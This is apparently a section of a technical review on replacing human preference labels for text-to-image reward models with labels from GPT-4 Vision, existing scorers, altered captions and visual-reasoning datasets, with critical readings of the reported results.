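Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), a different group from the one behind HPDv2, replaced human annotators with GPT-4 Vision, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*. They built their dataset, VisionPrefer, from a public collection of 1.5 million user prompts. About 15% of these named the artist Greg Rutkowski, so they used GPT-4 Vision to rewrite prompts in plainer language. Several image generators produced four images for each prompt. GPT-4 Vision then rated each image on match with the prompt, aesthetics, fidelity and harmlessness, and gave a written reason for each rating. In each comparison, the image with the higher average rating was labeled as preferred.

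VisionPrefer has about 1.2 million comparisons. Wu and colleagues give the number of prompts as 179,000 in one place and 613,000 in another. The smaller number is more plausible because four pictures per prompt make six pairs, which comes to about 1.07 million pairs for 179,000 prompts and 3.7 million for 613,000.

Anyone can recompute a label from the four ratings. Suppose the plain picture of four apples gets 5 for match, 3 for aesthetics, 4 for fidelity and 5 for harmlessness, and the beautiful picture of three gets 3, 5, 4 and 5. Both average 4.25, so they tie. The decision to weight the four ratings equally lets better aesthetics make up for a missing apple, whereas VisionReward fitted its weights to people's choices.

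The written reasons deserve less trust. In one published example, the prompt asked for a toy giraffe dancing in a ballet skirt. According to the comment on fidelity, the giraffe isn't dancing and its skirt isn't a ballet skirt, but the comment on harmlessness describes the same giraffe as dancing in a ballet skirt, as the prompt asked. Training ignored these comments, so the contradiction did no direct harm, but it is a reason to doubt that the comments explain the ratings.

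To test the labels, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model called VP-Score, with the same design as ImageReward, and measured how often it predicted human choices:

| Reward model | Training comparisons | ImageReward test set | HPDv2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP-Score | About 1.2 million, by GPT-4 Vision | 66.3% | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| ImageReward | 136,892, by people | 65.1% | 74.0% | 61.1% |
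| HPSv2 | 645,090, by people | 65.7% | 83.3% | 67.4% |
| PickScore | 583,747, by people | 62.9% | 79.8% | 70.5% |

VP-Score is most fairly compared with ImageReward, which it outperforms on all three test sets. But VP-Score was trained on about nine times as many labeled comparisons, and on different images, so the result doesn't show that a label from GPT-4 Vision is as useful as one from a person. HPSv2 and PickScore still score highest on the test sets that match their training data.

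Wu and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against VP-Score and against other reward models, and three people ranked the pictures. The generator trained against VP-Score won or tied more than half of its comparisons with each rival. A generator could do this while losing more often than it won, for example with 35% wins, 20% ties and 45% losses.

The generators differed much more on safety. When they were given unsafe prompts, a detector flagged 4.4% of the pictures from the VP-Score version, 21.1% from the HPSv2 version and 22.3% from the PickScore version. Harmlessness was one of GPT-4 Vision's four criteria, whereas Pick-a-Pic's users chose whichever images they liked.

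GPT-4 Vision matched human labels roughly 70% of the time. It matched them more often when scoring each picture than when ranking two directly, though Kao and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction for Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer judge, agreed with experts on 70.8% of MMRB2's pairs, but the test sets differ, so we can't tell from these two figures whether judges have improved.

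### What model judges and people respond to

Two judges can agree on most pairs of images and still base their choices on different qualities. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of generated images on aesthetics, artifacts, anatomy, composition, presence of the requested objects, style and overall quality. They put the same questions to several vision-language models.

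On overall quality, PickScore's correlation with people's ratings was 0.50, GPT-4o's was 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.41. People and the two language models differed in how their own ratings correlated with one another. People's overall ratings correlated strongly with their ratings of every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, whereas Claude's overall ratings did correlate strongly with its ratings of object presence. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes correlated only weakly with each other.

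Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude from the weak correlations in GPT-4o's ratings that models haven't learned to relate these attributes as people do, but other explanations are possible. One person rated all seven attributes of a pair, and someone who likes a picture may rate it higher on all of them, which would strengthen the correlations in the human ratings. Random errors in a model's ratings would weaken its correlations. Some independence between the ratings is desirable in a reward with named criteria, because it lets a developer see which quality changed.

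Claude's attention to the objects matters more for training. A generator trained with such a judge would probably be rewarded more for drawing the fourth apple than one trained on these people's votes. Some developers would welcome that, but they couldn't describe the result as human preference.

The researchers also built tests for single attributes. For anatomy, they rendered 50,000 3D human figures, half with joints bent in impossible ways. For composition, they checked whether one household object was in the stated direction from another.

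| Judge | Anatomy | Composition | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% |
| Best model trained on such tasks | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% |

When judging anatomy, the models tended to reject unusual but possible poses, such as a person kicking a ball. When asked to estimate the joint angles before answering, they gave reasonable estimates, but their accuracy was still only 46% to 54%, and guessing would score 50%.

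Both models in the table are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. A judge that fails on joint angles could still detect a hand with six fingers. But GPT-4 Vision is older than both models, and VisionPrefer used it for the fidelity rating, which covers distorted bodies and makes up a quarter of each picture's score.

### Existing reward models as annotators

Reward models take less compute to run than a large vision-language model. In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) used four generators to produce one image each for 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. They then compared the four images for each prompt in pairs, using five existing scorers (HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore, VQAScore and ImageReward). Each image is in three comparisons per scorer, or 15 in total, and its score $\phi$ is the fraction it wins, so an image that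 wins 12 scores 0.8.

Their training method, RankDPO, adds up the Diffusion-DPO loss over all pairs in a ranking and gives each pair a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \big|2^{\phi_i} - 2^{\phi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the rank of picture $i$, with 1 for the best. If four pictures score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the pair of best and worst gets about 28 times the weight of the third and fourth pictures' pair. Training therefore concentrates on large differences near the top and gives little weight to pairs with similar scores at the bottom, where the scorers' order is least reliable.

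Karthik and colleagues put the cost of their dataset at about $200, compared with $50,000 for Pick-a-Pic. The $50,000 can't be wages, since Kirstain and colleagues hired no annotators. The $200 leaves out the largest expense, which was collecting the human votes used to train four of the five scorers. Judging by their datasets, those four were trained on more than two million human comparisons. A developer can reuse them for almost nothing only because other people have already collected the votes.

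The results for SDXL below use the question trees of *Davidsonian Scene Graph* to measure how well pictures match long prompts:

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 74.65 |
| Pick-a-Pic, human votes | 76.74 |
| New pictures, random labels | 75.66 |
| New pictures, labels from HPSv2.1 | 78.04 |
| New pictures, labels from five scorers | 78.84 |
| The same, with RankDPO's weights | 79.26 |

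Without the weights, the machine-labelled data beat the human votes by 2.1 points. But the two datasets also contain different pictures, and Pick-a-Pic's come from older generators at lower resolution, so the labels may not account for the whole gain. The row with random labels is a more useful comparison because it has the same pictures as the rows below it. The scorers' labels added 3.2 points over random ones, so they clearly contain useful information. It is unknown whether human labels on the new pictures would have added more.

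An auditor can trace the vote count to how each scorer ranked each picture, but still can't see the reasons for those rankings. Combining five scorers helps only when their faults differ. Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1, PickScore and MPS, a majority of the panel, all favour attractive faces. Wang and colleagues' 2026 method, which scores whole groups of pictures with a pretrained reward model, also inherits that model's faults.

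### Altered captions

Cheng Xian and colleagues train their generator to prefer a picture's original caption to an altered one, so they don't need a scorer. Their data come from a public collection of a million captioned pictures. A language model alters the captions and can change the objects, their attributes, their arrangement or the setting, so anyone can read how the right caption differs from the wrong one.

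Some kinds of edit helped more than others. Leaving out changes to objects lowered the share of prompts on which CLIP scored the trained generator's picture higher than the original generator's, from 57.3% to 55.6% for the DPO version. Leaving out changes to the arrangement improved some scores. Cheng Xian and colleagues suspect that words like "left" and "right" are ambiguous when the caption doesn't give the viewpoint, so a caption meant to be wrong may sometimes describe the picture correctly.

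They also compared their method with published results from training on Pick-a-Pic's human votes. Across two prompt sets and four automatic scores, the DPO version of their method had the higher win rate in seven of eight cases. The version using a different loss, KTO, had lower win rates than its human-labelled counterpart on HPSv2 and ImageReward for both prompt sets. On Pick-a-Pic's prompts, for example, its HPSv2 win rate was 71.4%, compared with 84.4% for the human-labelled version.

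They describe this as comparable performance without any human annotation. That isn't quite true of this experiment, because it used only the winning pictures from Pick-a-Pic, which people had chosen. The million-picture experiments avoid this problem.

### Visual reasoning tests as preference pairs

Su and colleagues also pair one picture with two captions, but they train a reward model instead of a generator. They do this because learning from preferences seems to damage abilities that a judge needs. They trained Qwen3-2B, a small vision-language model, on ImageReward's votes and tested it before and after. Every test except the one in the last column requires the model to score a correct description of a picture above an incorrect one.

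| Reward model | Spatial relations (CVBench) | Positions (WhatsUp) | Counting (CVBench) | Counting up to ten (CountBench) | Human votes (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 87.3% | 91.2% | 60.4% | 82.8% | 55.3% |
| Trained on votes | 78.9% | 73.2% | 59.0% | 82.9% | 66.3% |
| Trained on votes and one-picture pairs | 74.5% | 92.2% | 71.7% | 90.2% | 66.3% |

Su and colleagues conclude that preference training weakens visual reasoning. The evidence is strong for spatial relations, where a second small model showed the same pattern, but mixed for counting. Scores here barely changed on one counting test and didn't change on the other, while HPSv3 scored 8 points below the network it came from on the first test and about 1 point above it on the second.

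Several standard remedies for the loss of visual reasoning had mixed results. Training fewer of the network's weights preserved little of this ability and made the model somewhat less accurate at predicting human votes. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones didn't help. Training the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score, instead of adding a new output, preserved most of the ability but lowered accuracy in predicting human votes by about 2 points.

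What worked was different data. They kept 119,765 of ImageReward's pairs and added 37,444 pairs from five existing datasets, about a quarter of the total:

| Source | Pairs | How the wrong caption differs |
|---|---|---|
| TallyQA | 10,318 | The count is off by one |
| SpatialSense | 9,712 | The relation is reversed, such as "above" for "under" |
| CLEVR | 8,750 | Two objects swap attributes |
| VSR | 6,664 | The relation is reversed |
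| ColorSwap | 2,000 | Two objects swap colours |

The pairs required no new human labels, and a reader can see what each one is meant to teach the model. The trained model still outputs a scalar reward, so only the training data is easier to interpret.

The extra pairs restored performance on position and raised counting above its starting level, without hurting performance on human votes. Spatial relations on CVBench got worse, even though two of the five datasets train that skill. Supplying the same five datasets as ordinary questions and answers raised average visual accuracy from 78.4% to 82.2%, while the pair format raised it to 85.3%. Much of the gain therefore comes from the data, regardless of format.

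### What one-picture pairs isolate

Suppose a score is the sum of how good the picture looks, $a(x)$, a constant for the prompt, $g(c)$, and how well the two match, $m(c,x)$. With one picture and two captions, the difference in scores is

$$g(c^w) - g(c^l) + m(c^w,x) - m(c^l,x)$$

Both captions in a pair are scored against the same picture, so the model can't succeed by learning which picture is prettier. Su and colleagues conclude that the pairs isolate visual understanding, but the prompt constants don't cancel, so a model could still lower its loss by learning which captions sound plausible. For example, "the lamp is above the desk" is true more often than "the lamp is under the desk", so a model could score it higher regardless of the picture. ColorSwap avoids this because each caption is right for one of two pictures, as in InstructEngine's square.

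The same objection applies to the tests that use two captions, but not to MJ-Bench, which Su and colleagues also ran. In MJ-Bench, people have marked which of two generated pictures better matches a single prompt, so the prompt constant cancels. The extra pairs raised accuracy on this test from 62.4% to 68.0% overall and from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting, so the model did learn to use the content of the pictures.

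Su and colleagues report average improvements in generated pictures, measured on GenEval, of 4.0% for best-of-$n$ selection and 5.5% for reinforcement learning. The 4.0% is close to the model's average lead, in percentage points, over seven other scorers when each chose from 50 pictures. Its lead over the best of them was smaller, at 2.1 points with the generator SD-Turbo and 2.4 with FLUX.1 Schnell. With FLUX.1 Schnell, the runner-up was the original CLIP, which has no preference training.

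The extra pairs mattered far more in reinforcement learning than in selection. Without them, the reward model was only slightly worse at picking among pictures. But when it was used to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the generator's GenEval accuracy fell from about 46% to 39%. With the extra pairs, accuracy rose to 61.5%. Training can push the generator towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas a best-of-50 filter can choose only among pictures the generator already makes.

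Su and colleagues obtained the 61.5% by training with ten denoising steps and no classifier-free guidance, settings that they acknowledge give poor pictures to begin with. Liu and colleagues reported 63% for the same generator in normal use, before any training. The experiment shows which reward works better for training under these settings, but not that the trained generator beats the original at its best.

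### Training a judge and training a generator

Lu and colleagues found the opposite in InstructEngine, where adding comparisons between captions for the same picture made SDXL worse. The likely reason is that lowering the wrong caption's score has different drawbacks for a judge than for a generator.

A judge can lower that score by any amount. If it scores every picture for the prompt "five trees" 3 points too low, their ranking stays the same. A generator, however, can lower its implicit score only by denoising worse under that caption, which may also harm its other pictures. Suppose its error on a picture of three trees is 0.100 with the right caption and 0.101 with "five trees". Raising the second error to 0.110 makes the gap ten times as wide without improving anything. But "five trees" is a valid prompt, and the pair contains no picture of five trees to learn from.

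Qwen3-2B and a generator also have different starting points. Qwen3-2B could already tell most correct captions from incorrect ones, whereas a generator has only been trained to produce pictures from text. The extra pairs mainly helped Qwen3-2B keep its ability to judge captions while it learned from votes.

This is still a hypothesis, because neither group trained a judge and a generator on the same pairs. The difference also doesn't always hold, since Cheng Xian and colleagues got one-picture pairs to work for a generator once they capped the error under the wrong caption.

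### Checking machine labels against people

Machine labels reflect the criteria that the labeller's builders included and those they left out. Cheng Xian and colleagues told their language model to avoid simple colour changes, so a reward model probably learns little about colour from their pairs. Su and colleagues cover counts, colours and positions, but not hands. Developers can find such gaps by reading the instructions, but the instructions don't show how much people would mind the gaps.

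Automatic scores can't settle that question, because they often come from the same source as the labels. Karthik and colleagues report that training raised SDXL's VQAScore from 84.33 to 87.52, but VQAScore was one of the five scorers used to make the labels. When they also asked people to compare pictures for 450 prompts, people preferred the RankDPO version to both the original SDXL and the version trained on Pick-a-Pic. Cheng Xian and colleagues and Su and colleagues judge their trained generators only by automatic measures.

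Testing a labeller against human judgments costs far less than collecting a human training set. At the rate paid for HPDv2, ten judgments on each of 1,000 pairs would cost under 10,000 yuan, or about $1,400. That would measure a win rate to within about 3 percentage points and show how often the judges agree. The test should use pictures the generator makes after training, because a labeller that matched human judgments on the old pictures may be wrong about the new ones.
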